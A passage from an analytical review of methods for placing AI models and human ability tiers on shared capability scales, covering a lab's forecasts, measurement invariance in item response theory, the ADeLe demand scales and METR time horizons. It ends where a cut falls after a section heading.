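To get the dates, the lab measured how fast the record on each axis had risen over a year and a half and extended that rate in a straight line. It did this for many plausible sets of abilities, which gives a range of dates. The 95% ranges span several years. The lab made the forecasts at the end of August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so they don't reflect the newest models.

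Scientific knowledge and reasoning is the axis with the most direct evidence comparing models with experts. On WMDP Chemistry, which asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, people with a PhD in the field scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%. The scores were 60.5% and 87.5% on WMDP Biology, and 81.2% and 94.6% on GPQA Diamond. The lab estimates a probability of between 0.85 and 0.95 that models have passed each human tier.

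The fit, though, places every model since 2023 above the human tiers on this axis. The lab's one-axis fit had placed Domain Experts level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Some of this change must come from the new human scores, including the low ones on WMDP. The compensatory formula may also contribute. If experts have high Fluid Intelligence, it can account for part of their 81.2% on GPQA, so the fit can assign them less scientific knowledge. The lab thinks the result reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

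Top Performers have scores on only two benchmarks, GeoBench and BIG-Bench Hard, and neither is a science benchmark. The claim that models have passed every tier is therefore much better supported for ordinary specialists than for the best scientists.

**Fluid Intelligence.** Average people have scores on all three benchmarks that best define this axis: 77% on ARC-AGI, 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and 99.9% on VPCT (from three volunteers). Skilled Generalists have a score only on ARC-AGI, and Domain Experts and Top Performers have no scores on any of the three. The positions of these last two groups depend on the imposed ordering and on what their other results imply about this ability, and so does the spring 2027 forecast for Domain Experts.

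**Agentic Capabilities.** None of the human scores come from the three benchmarks that define this axis. The closest is probably the Skilled Generalists' score on OSWorld. The lab acknowledges that only a handful of measurements support the human tiers on this axis. Committees of Domain Experts have only three scores: the combined FrontierMath result and the graders' agreement rates for finance and law. The agreement rates don't measure ability. Almost no human data supports the projected date of mid-2027 for these committees.

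**Legacy QA.** People lead on this axis, but the eight benchmarks that measure it most purely have no results from models released after mid-2024. Many of the older models scored around 90%. Newer models' positions come from the assumption about model families, so the lab excluded this axis from its forecasts and describes the human lead as an artefact of the data.

### How the ordering affects the human range

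The fit can't provide evidence that experts are more able than Skilled Generalists, because the lab ruled out the opposite from the start. That assumption is plausible for most pairs of tiers, but less plausible for every ability at once. A PhD biologist could easily be worse at competition mathematics than a high-school student who trains for it. The lab avoids this conflict partly by combining different people in one tier. Its Domain Expert has a biologist's scores in biology, a chemist's in chemistry and an Olympiad medallist's in mathematics, a profile that probably no single person has.

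An ordering can also create a gap between tiers where there is no data. Suppose we know nothing about the difference between two tiers, and describe our uncertainty with a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If we then rule out negative values, the remaining values average 0.8, so the higher tier is 0.8 units ahead on average even though nobody in it has taken a test. The lab's ordering doesn't set the size of any gap, but it can have this effect on an axis where a tier has few scores. This fit's estimates of the width of the human range are therefore most trustworthy where both tiers took the same benchmarks.

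### Two placements of the human tiers

All ten runs found the same four axes, but four of the runs placed the human tiers differently. Averaged over the nine tiers, those runs placed people 2.71 units lower on Agentic Capabilities, 1.58 higher on Legacy QA and 0.71 higher on Fluid Intelligence. The difference on Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning was 0.04. On a benchmark that depends only on Agentic Capabilities, with a loading of 1 and no guessing floor, a drop of 2.71 units lowers an expected score from 50% to 6%.

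Eighteen small or older AI models also moved on the agentic axis, nine up and nine down, while the results for the frontier models stayed the same.

Both placements fit the scores equally well, so the data don't favor either. The six-to-four split between runs doesn't mean that one placement has a 60% probability, because when runs settle on different solutions and rarely move between them, the split depends largely on where they started.

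The agentic forecasts change the most. In the four runs, AI models are about to pass every human tier, whereas in the other six they have only just reached Skilled Generalists. On Fluid Intelligence, the four runs put the best models below even average people instead of above them. The lab estimates that switching between the two placements shifts crossing dates by a few months to years.

Two findings hold in both groups of runs. AI models are ahead of specialists on the science axis, and direct results on three benchmarks support this. Experts are ahead of the best models from before September 2026 on Fluid Intelligence, although the evidence for this comes mainly from less specialised people who solved the puzzles. All ten runs used the same human ordering, so their agreement can't confirm that ordering.

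The lab proposes running the older question-answering benchmarks on current models, which would replace guesses with data on the fourth axis. It also wants to fit an older snapshot of the data and compare the forecasts with the results of later models. That would test whether progress on each axis continues in a straight line, but not whether the human tiers are in the right place. Someone would have to give ARC-AGI-2 and SWE-Bench Pro to the same experts who take the science tests to settle that.

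## Whether questions measure the same thing in people and in models

Placing people and AI models on one axis assumes that a benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for both. Average scores can't show whether this is true, because two groups can reach the same average by getting different questions right. Checking it requires answers to individual questions, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues AI evaluations should have to publish. Researchers can also use these answers to check whether a benchmark measures the intended capability or something incidental, such as how the questions are formatted.

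Individual answers also show that some questions measure ability much better than others. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) analysed about 6,500 models' answers to MMLU, the 57-subject exam. For 3,697 of its 14,042 questions, they estimated a slope of zero, meaning that stronger models were no more likely than weaker ones to answer correctly.

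The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two test-takers with equal scores can get different positions on the scale because questions differ in slope. Suppose a test has ten questions with a slope of 2 and ten with a slope of 0.5, all with a difficulty of 0. One model gets 8 steep questions and 4 shallow ones right, and another gets 4 steep and 8 shallow ones right. Both score 60%, but their best-fitting capabilities are 0.57 and −0.05. If the slopes are estimated from AI models' answers, people get more credit for questions that separate strong models from weak ones, whether or not those questions separate experts from novices.

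### Measurement invariance and its weaker forms

Measurement invariance means that test-takers with the same capability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use a definition from 1993 by Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the capability, y is a value of ξ, g is the group (people or models) and F is the probability distribution. Once we know a test-taker's capability, learning whether it is a person or a model should tell us nothing more about its answers.

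Metric invariance is a weaker condition that requires equal slopes but allows difficulties to differ between the groups. Suppose every question has a slope of 1 for both people and models but is 2 units harder for people than for equally capable models. A scale calibrated on models would then place novices and experts 2 units too low. The distance between them would still be right because both positions are off by the same amount. Metric invariance is therefore enough to measure the width of the human range, but a difference in difficulties could still bias the estimated date when models reach novice level.

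Unequal slopes distort the measured gap in capability between novices and experts. If a question has a slope of 1 for models and 0.5 for people, a difference of 1 logit between novices and experts corresponds to 2 units of capability. A scale that uses the models' slope would show only 1 unit.

Psychometricians also check individual questions for differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. A lower score isn't enough to show this, since the group may be less capable overall. Researchers therefore usually match the groups on ability using anchor items, which are questions assumed to work the same way in both groups. They then check whether each remaining question is harder or easier for one group than the match predicts.

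Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this method to translated benchmarks, comparing about 100 language models' answers in English and in other languages. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. They traced the instability in the rankings to particular questions that shifted in translation, not to a general effect of language.

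Question difficulties were much more consistent across translations than slopes were. On a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages, the average rank correlation between two languages was about 0.5 for difficulty and 0.1 for slope. No people took part, but the result is a reason for caution about any estimate of the human range. Slopes determine distances, and they were mostly inconsistent even under translation, which is a smaller change than replacing a model with a person.

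### Equal averages, opposite difficulties

The choice of anchors can determine which group appears more capable. In this example, a group of people and a group of models answer the same four questions. For simplicity, we set both groups' capability to 0 and every question's slope to 1.

| Question | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for models | People's score | Models' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
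| A | −2 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| B | −1 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| C | 1 | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| D | 2 | −2 | 12% | 88% |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

A scale built from averages puts people and models at the same position, which implies that they will do equally well on the next test. But if that test consists of questions like A, people will score 88% and models 12%.

If we use A and B as anchors, we assume they are equally hard for both groups and attribute the models' low scores to low capability. The two groups' logits differ by 4 on A and by 2 on B, which puts people 3 units ahead on average. If we use C and D instead, models are 3 units ahead. We can't tell from the answers alone which pair is right. We also can't detect a shift that affects every question equally, because it looks the same as a difference in capability.

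A shared scale can still work when some questions are harder for people and others are harder for models. If these differences follow no pattern, they largely cancel out over a long test. When a question's difficulty typically differs by 1 unit between the two groups, the average over 100 unrelated questions would be off by only about 0.1. The differences don't cancel out if they depend on the kind of question, for example if visual puzzles favour people and factual recall favours models. The result then depends on how many questions of each kind the test includes.

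### People and models on the same questions

Lalor, Wu and Yu estimated the difficulties and slopes for their 2016 scale from online workers' answers alone, then used the scale to score a language system. The system's position on the scale is meaningful only if the questions worked the same way for it as for the workers, which the workers' answers can't show. In 2019, the same researchers estimated difficulties from artificial crowds of neural networks instead. According to Takayama and Shimizu, the 2019 researchers found discrepancies between what was hard for people and for machines.

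In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) fitted one statistical model to answers from both people and AI systems. They used questions from Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question starts with an obscure clue and gets easier sentence by sentence. They treated the first clue alone as one item, the first two clues together as another, and so on, for a total of 3,042 items.

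The human answers came from 155 experienced players. Most had tried only a few dozen questions, so the researchers combined them into 20 artificial test-takers: five single players, five groups of 5, five groups of 10 and five groups of 15. When several members of a group had answered the same question, the researchers went with the majority. About 70 AI systems, ranging from programs that search Wikipedia to GPT-4 Turbo, answered the same questions.

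The statistical model, called CAIMIRA, has five abilities. For each one, a question has a difficulty and a relevance, and the relevances add up to 1. The chance of a correct answer is

S(sum over abilities of relevance × (skill − difficulty))

where S is the logistic curve. Suppose a question has a relevance of 0.7 for one ability and 0.3 for another. A player whose skill is 1 above the difficulty on the first and 1 below on the second has a total of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and a 60% chance. A system with the reverse profile has a 40% chance. CAIMIRA calculates relevance and difficulty from the question's text, so it can also make predictions about questions that nobody has answered.

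People did best on what Gor and colleagues call abductive recall, working out what a question is about from indirect hints and then remembering the answer. Large language models often beat people on history and events, where the clues are complicated but mention specific facts. Both did well on science.

The human lead on abductive recall is less certain than it looks. Players choose when to answer, and those who wait for a later clue probably didn't know the answer earlier. If they then answer correctly, the researchers count them as correct on all later clues but not as wrong on the earlier ones. This probably inflates human accuracy on items with only one clue, which include many of the hardest abductive questions. Majority votes also help the larger groups, and GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players on some of these tasks. But the questions have been public since 2011, so the models may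 have seen them in training.

CAIMIRA also gives each question the same difficulties and relevances for people and models. It can represent different strengths across the five abilities, but it assumes measurement invariance within each ability rather than testing it. Because all the players were experienced, the study can't show how far novices are from experts.

More recent joint studies have even less human data. Takayama and Shimizu describe a 2026 study in which Ebara and colleagues used answers from four language models and three physicians to 50 medical ethics scenarios. If the slope is 1, a difficulty estimated from N independent answers has a standard error of at least 2/√N units. With three physicians, the standard error is at least about 1.2 units, which is far too large to tell whether a scenario is harder for physicians than for models.

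### When the order of difficulty carries over

Much of the remaining evidence comes from test developers who hope to replace some of the people in trial runs with language models. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 models with human test-takers on multiple-choice questions in three subjects. The models' answers resembled people's most in reading comprehension, but the correlations were not very strong overall. The researchers advise against using models in place of human test-takers without further adjustment.

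Questions can have a similar order of difficulty for people and models even if the difficulty values differ. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which difficulties obtained from GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.83 with human ones. The typical error was 1.90 units, although the human difficulties only ranged from −2 to 2. Part of this error could come from a shift common to all questions or a difference in spread, and rescaling would remove both. But if the human difficulties were evenly spread over that range, a correlation of 0.83 would still leave a typical error of about 0.6 units after rescaling.

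Zhou and colleagues ran their own experiment with 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to predict a typical student's answers, the resulting problem difficulties had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the human ones. They then gave the model descriptions of students who had mastered some skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, but not others. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the combinations of skills were chosen at random and to 0.90 when each combination was as common as it was among the real students. The typical error fell from 6.31 units to 1.30 and 0.90, respectively.

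This was the best result among eight model set-ups, and the last condition used data from the same students whose difficulties it was meant to recover. The result also measures how well a model imitates students, whereas a shared capability scale requires measuring which questions are difficult for the model itself. The low correlation without descriptions is also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues note that models' answers are usually too accurate and too uniform, and if almost every answer is correct, there are too few mistakes to show which questions are harder.

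*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) also reports a lack of variety among personas (characters played by a language model), which it compares with people on a scale calibrated on people. On six of the seven items in each subscale, the personas' deviations from the predicted answers had less than 70% of the expected variance. After the researchers merged the two lowest answer categories, only 6.3% and 6.5% of the personas gave the lowest answer to every item on the two subscales, compared with 25.8% and 8.6% of people. Simulated novices are therefore a poor substitute for real ones at the bottom of the human range.

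### The dispute over human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop interpreting AI models' scores on human tests as measures of human traits. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that a psychological or educational test is calibrated for a particular population, and its questions may not relate to the same trait outside that population. The trait may not exist in AI models, or may take a different form.

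The personality-test statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

The example is weaker than the general argument. All 100 sets of answers came from one model, so they varied mostly because of random sampling rather than differences between test-takers. One person who took the test 100 times might produce a similarly weak pattern. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. Personality tests also differ from capability tests, whose questions have right answers, which makes a model's success easier to interpret.

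*AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends adaptive testing, which chooses each question based on the model's results so far. An earlier paper, *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023), favours item response theory because it can compare systems that have answered different questions. There is good evidence that these methods work among AI models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) used 16 well-chosen questions per model to predict scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error below 7 percentage points.

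The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Sühr and colleagues also want AI researchers to use psychometric methods, and they accept that benchmarks can rank models. They object to using a calibrated test on a new population without checking that it still works. Krumdick and colleagues' result doesn't address that objection, because all their test-takers were AI models.

The objection also applies in reverse to the scales in the previous sections, where people are the new population. It does not apply to direct comparisons. If specialists score 81% on a set of chemistry questions and a model scores 95%, the model did better on those questions, whether or not they measure the same thing in both. Measurement invariance is necessary when researchers use the result to predict how the specialists and the model would compare on other questions. Every position on a capability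 scale implies such a prediction.

### Few independent models

Testing for invariance requires good estimates of each question's difficulty for both groups, and there are few AI models compared with the number of people who take a typical educational test. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions than the human tests the standard methods were designed for. Krumdick and colleagues' data set, for example, has 65 models and 109,564 questions.

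Adding questions makes the estimate of each model's position on the scale more precise, but estimating a question's position more precisely requires testing more models. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the uncertainty about a question fell in proportion to the square root of the number of models, so halving it took four times as many models. Asking the same model again doesn't help much, because the answers still come from the same test-taker.

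With 65 independent models, the standard error of a question's estimated difficulty is at least 0.25 units by the 2/√N formula. If 536 people answered the same question, its difficulty for people and for models would have to differ by more than about 0.5 units to be distinguishable from chance. This threshold is higher when the models are related, like the modified versions in Kipnis and colleagues' data. If the 65 models behaved like only 12 independent ones, the difference would have to exceed 1.1 units, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in Ho and colleagues' fit.

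Many fitting programs assume that capability follows a bell curve, but Jiang and colleagues warn that models' capabilities may be skewed or clustered. Similar departures occur outside AI. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, examined 504 data sets from 273 studies and found skewed distributions, heavy tails and occasionally several peaks. When Lee dropped the bell-curve assumption but kept the item estimates fixed, the reliability of the scores usually changed little. Refitting the whole model made a larger difference in some data sets. A joint sample of people and models may well have separate clusters, so researchers should check that their results don't depend on the bell-curve assumption.

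### One model, two test protocols

A model's position on the scale can also depend on how researchers record its answers. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appear both on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and in HELM, Stanford's evaluation project. Both projects tested the models on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt. The leaderboard data give the probability a model assigned to the correct option, while HELM recorded whether the model answered correctly. On the same scale, the HELM data tended to give higher ability estimates.

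A model's position on the scale can depend on how its answers are scored. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct option on 80 out of 100 questions and 0.1 on the other 20. Its average probability for the correct option is 50%, a logit of 0. If it always picks its most probable option, and that option is wrong on the other 20 questions, it scores 80%, a logit of 1.39. Its position moves by about 1.4 units with no change in what it knows.

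When Takayama and Shimizu converted the leaderboard's probabilities into single answers, the average results came much closer to HELM's. Results for individual models and subjects still differed in both directions, possibly because of the prompts or slightly different model versions. People normally give one answer per question, so the right-or-wrong format is the fairer comparison. Even then, a difference between people and models may come from the testing conditions rather than the questions.

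### A test that could link people and models

Takayama and Shimizu suggest calibrating people and language models together, provided that researchers check for differential item functioning and account for some models being related. Existing studies show that people and models would have to answer the same questions with the same tools, number of attempts and answer format. Researchers could test each group under several versions of any condition that can't be identical, such as time limits, to see how much it affects the results.

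The human sample should run from novices to specialists, and the questions from easy to very hard. Each person need answer only some of the questions. If 1,000 people each answered 50 out of 200, every question would get 250 answers, enough to measure its difficulty for people to within about 0.25 units at best. Questions should be assigned at random within each level of expertise, so that novices try some of the hardest and specialists some of the easiest. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lacked scores from these pairings when its fit ranked average people above experts. Such scores would also allow researchers to estimate slopes among people separately from slopes among models.

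There may be too few independent models to estimate the difficulty of single questions with equal precision. With 12 models, each question's difficulty would be uncertain by about 1.1 units. Researchers could instead compare groups of similar questions, such as 20 visual puzzles or 20 questions about obscure facts. If the errors on different questions are independent, the average difficulty of 20 questions would be uncertain by about 0.25 units.

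Questions that behave alike in both groups could then serve as anchors. This would give researchers a reason beyond the scores for choosing them, which matters because the choice can greatly affect the result, as the four-question example shows. The remaining questions would get separate difficulties for people and models. The researchers should also hold back some questions of every kind and predict the scores on them. If people and models at the same position get clearly different scores on those questions, the shared position doesn't describe both.

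## Scales defined by human success rates and human working time

Researchers can place a question on a difficulty scale before any model attempts it, using the share of people who can solve it or the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's position on that scale then depends only on its own answers. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, AI models' scores determine how hard each benchmark is, so a new model or benchmark can shift every other estimate.

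### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from ratings of the questions themselves. Its system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 dimensions. Eleven are cognitive, such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and its "volume", meaning how long it takes to answer. A rubric for each dimension describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three examples per level. For most areas of knowledge, levels 1 to 5 follow the stages of education from elementary school to graduate study. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

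To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per dimension, with three people on each question, and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the resulting human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Some questions were beyond the raters' expertise, so the check is probably weakest for the hardest questions, which matter most for placing experts.

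To find a model's ability on one dimension, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other dimension has a higher level. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama 3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, this level is 4.3. The model averages 62% on the roughly 3,800 questions used. If the 699 questions at level 5 appeared 500 times each, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

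The ratings capture much of what makes questions hard for models. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right, then tested it on benchmarks left out of its training. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the classifier gave the first a higher chance of success about 75% of the time, compared with 69% for a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions and 50% for guessing.

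The method works less well for models with uneven abilities. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a question at level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. A model with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science will probably fail because of its weak natural science. ADeLe counts the failure against the model's formal science ability and leaves the question out when estimating its natural science ability.

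The scale also has few reference points at the top. The battery contains no ratings above 5, but the lab finds that at least one model has passed level 5 on every group of dimensions. To make the fitted curve fall, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial data point with 0% success at level 20 and give it half the total weight in the fit. If a model still solves most level 5 questions, its estimated ability depends heavily on this artificial point.

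### From levels to shares of the population

Zhou and colleagues wanted each level to be equally demanding on every dimension. Using statistics on education, they judged that roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve a question at level l and adopted this as a rule of thumb for all 18 dimensions. They did not test the rule by giving the questions to a sample of people.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, by Romero and colleagues, tries to put human data behind the levels. The paper defines a question's level as

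level = −log_B(p) = ln(1/p) / ln(B)

A question's level is ln(1/p)/ln(B), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and B, the base, is the factor by which this share shrinks from one level to the next. If 1% of people can solve a question, its level is 4.61/2.30 = 2 with a base of 10, 4.61/1.63 = 2.8 with a base of 5.1, and 4.61/3.47 = 1.3 with a base of 32.

The two papers start the scale at different points. By the rule of thumb, the same question is at level 3, because one person in 10² can solve it. Zhou and colleagues also give a stricter definition, based on how large a random group must be to have a 95% chance of including someone who can solve the question. Such a group must contain about three solvers on average, so it needs about 300 members, and log₁₀(300) puts the question at about level 2.5. The choice of definition shifts the zero of the scale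 by up to one level, but it doesn't change the distances between questions, because a tenfold drop in the share of people who can solve a question adds one level under all three definitions.

### From school tests to the whole world

Romero and colleagues took their human success rates from five public sources, leaving out questions that depend on pictures.

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
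|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 | 300 |
| ICAR, a public reasoning test | Several samples, the largest mostly in their twenties | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 middle-aged and older British adults | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

None of these samples resembles the world's population, so the researchers used five language models to adjust the success rates. Each prompt contains a question, the sample's success rate, a description of the people tested, and instructions to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and other differences. In one PISA question, for example, students had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps and a formula, and 19% succeeded. Each model had to estimate the chance that a person chosen at random from everyone alive in 2025,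 including babies, would succeed.

The researchers could check the method only within a data set. They gave the language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as the younger participants or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the whole sample. On ICAR, the five models' average errors ranged from 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when the subgroup's rate is used unadjusted.

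On TIMSS, only two of the five models had smaller errors than the unadjusted rates, whose error was 12.9 points. The models' errors ranged from 12.1 to 16.4 points. All five were also worse at ranking the questions by difficulty, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.66, compared with 0.79 for the unadjusted rates. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious problem for a method meant to represent all of humanity, since most people live outside English-speaking countries.

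The step from a whole sample to the whole world is unchecked, because nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. The language models' estimates also differ. On TIMSS, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the pupils' success rates by 9 percentage points on average, and the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. If 60% of pupils solve a question, a world rate 9 points lower would be 51%, and one 44 points lower would be 16%.

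The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab considers the extrapolation "too fragile for now". It used the paper's data to place school pupils on the ADeLe scales directly, by defining a hypothetical pupil who solves every eighth-grade TIMSS question that at least 20% of pupils solved and fails all the others. This pupil is meant to represent someone at the threshold of the top fifth. The best models overtook this pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of dimensions that allowed a comparison.

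A real pupil at that threshold would probably be weaker. Some weaker pupils solve hard questions and some stronger ones miss them, so if only 20% of pupils solve a question, a pupil who just makes the top fifth has less than a 50% chance of solving it. Models may therefore have overtaken real pupils somewhat earlier. But the comparison covers only 13- and 14-year-olds, so most of the range of human ability remains unmeasured.

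### The fitted bases

To estimate a base for each dimension, Romero and colleagues selected the questions on which that dimension's level was the highest or tied for highest. They converted the estimated world success rates to difficulties on a base-10 scale, averaged the difficulties at each level and drew a straight line through the averages. If the line rises by m per level, the base is 10^m. For knowledge, m is 0.71, so the base is 5.1.

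| Dimension | Base | Level of a question that 1% of people solve | Success at level 1 relative to level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 2.0 | 10,000 times as common |
| Volume | 32 | 1.3 | 1,000,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | 1.6 | 87,000 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 2.4 | 2,000 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 2.8 | 670 times |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 8.3 | 9 times |
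| Comprehension | 1.6 | 9.8 | 7 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 20 | 2.5 times |

A base near 1 does not give a usable scale. In spatial reasoning, the share of people who succeed falls by a factor of only 2.5 from level 1 to level 5, the rubric's full range, and a question that 1% of people solve would be at level 20. The researchers conclude that the high levels on such dimensions are too easy and need harder questions. For mind modelling, the ability to reason about what others think and want, the line slopes downwards, meaning that questions with higher ratings were easier. They attribute this to a lack of examples at levels 3 and 4.

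The larger bases are uncertain too. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and an average of a few questions counts as much as an average of hundreds. Because the lines don't start at zero, a base shows how quickly success becomes rarer from one level to the next, but not what share of people would solve a question at a given level.

### The expert end of the scale

With a base of 10, level 5 stands for one person in 100,000. Even the UK Biobank's 168,415 participants would include only one or two people at that level, and their correct answers would be hard to tell apart from lucky guesses. Guessing alone gives a 25% success rate on a question with four options, so without a correction for guessing, no such question could rank above level 0.6. None of the five sources tested specialists on their own subjects. The upper part of the scale therefore relies on language models' estimates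 and on extrapolation from much easier questions.

Even with better data, a low success rate could mean either that a question is difficult or that few people have had a reason to learn the answer. If a language has 80,000 speakers, only about one person in 100,000 can answer a simple question in it, which puts the question at level 5. Much specialist knowledge is rare for the same reason, so a routine question from a small profession could rank above a puzzle that millions of people have tried and most have failed.

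A scale based purely on population shares also makes the human range equally wide in every domain. Suppose stronger people can solve everything that weaker people can. With a base of 10, the median person is then at level 0.3, the level of questions that half of humanity can solve, and someone who just makes the top 0.1% is at level 3. This gap of 2.7 levels depends only on the percentages, so it is the same for chess and chemistry.

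The rubrics can avoid this problem because they describe the task instead of the people who can do it. The same two people are 3.8 rubric levels apart on knowledge, with its fitted base of 5.1, and 1.8 levels apart on volume, with its base of 32. These distances do differ between dimensions, but they are only as accurate as the bases. Comparing people with models on the rubric levels also requires measurement invariance.

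### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures difficulty in time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The success rate again follows the logistic curve, S:

success rate = S(slope × (ln(time horizon) − ln(task length)))

The logarithm of the time skilled people need for a task replaces a benchmark's difficulty, so models' results don't influence this measure. If a model has a time horizon of one hour and the slope is 0.7, it completes 62% of half-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks.

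In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. It is easier to picture what these numbers mean than to interpret capabilities of 1.60 and 2.65, the two models' positions in Ho and colleagues' fit. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for a conversion. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that appear in both data sets, using the rest for validation, and obtained

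time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

For GPT-5, this is exp(9.78 − 4.58) = exp(5.20), or about 181 minutes. For GPT-4, it is 3.8 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a capability of 2.22, it is 37 minutes, compared with 60 in METR's January table.

The fit has an R² of 0.85. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone predict the time horizon with an R² of 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models is 0.62. FrontierMath reaches 0.97, but with only about ten models. The R² is negative for SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, so its predictions were worse than predicting the average time horizon for every model. Combining benchmarks helps, although part of the agreement arises because newer models tend to be better on both measures.

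This formula implies that the time horizon doubles with every ln(2)/3.69 = 0.19 units of capability, which takes 4.1 months at 0.55 units a year. The paper's main text gives a doubling time of around 5 months, but a footnote calculates about 4, which agrees with the formula. A doubling time of 5 months would require a rise of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the paper's confidence interval. METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was shorter than either, at 89 days.

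Long forecasts are very sensitive to small errors, because a difference of 0.1 units in capability changes the time horizon by about 45%. Ho and colleagues project a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028. Under the formula, this corresponds to a time horizon of roughly 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of work around the clock or 48 weeks at 40 hours each. The paper reports 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30.

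### Where the measurements run out

METR's tasks have become too short for the best models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already measured at least 16 hours. The statistical method also affects the results, though less. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about 0.06 units of capability.

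In Ho and colleagues' fit, a time horizon of 16 hours corresponds to a capability of 3.1, only 0.45 units above GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 167 is equivalent to a capability of about 3.4 by the rough conversion used earlier. That corresponds to a time horizon of about 42 hours if the line fitted to weaker models continues unchanged, but METR's current tasks can't test that assumption.

ADeLe's volume dimension has the same upper limit, since its top level, 5, starts at 16 hours of work. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found that the best models' ability on this dimension had risen roughly linearly over time. Except at the bottom of the scale, each level represents ten times as much working time as the one below, so a linear rise in level means exponential growth in working time, as in METR's data. The lab treats the two results as consistent but warns that their absolute values are hard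 to compare. ADeLe also relies on GPT-4o to rate working times, whereas METR's scale is meant to reflect how long people actually take.

### Novices and experts against the clock

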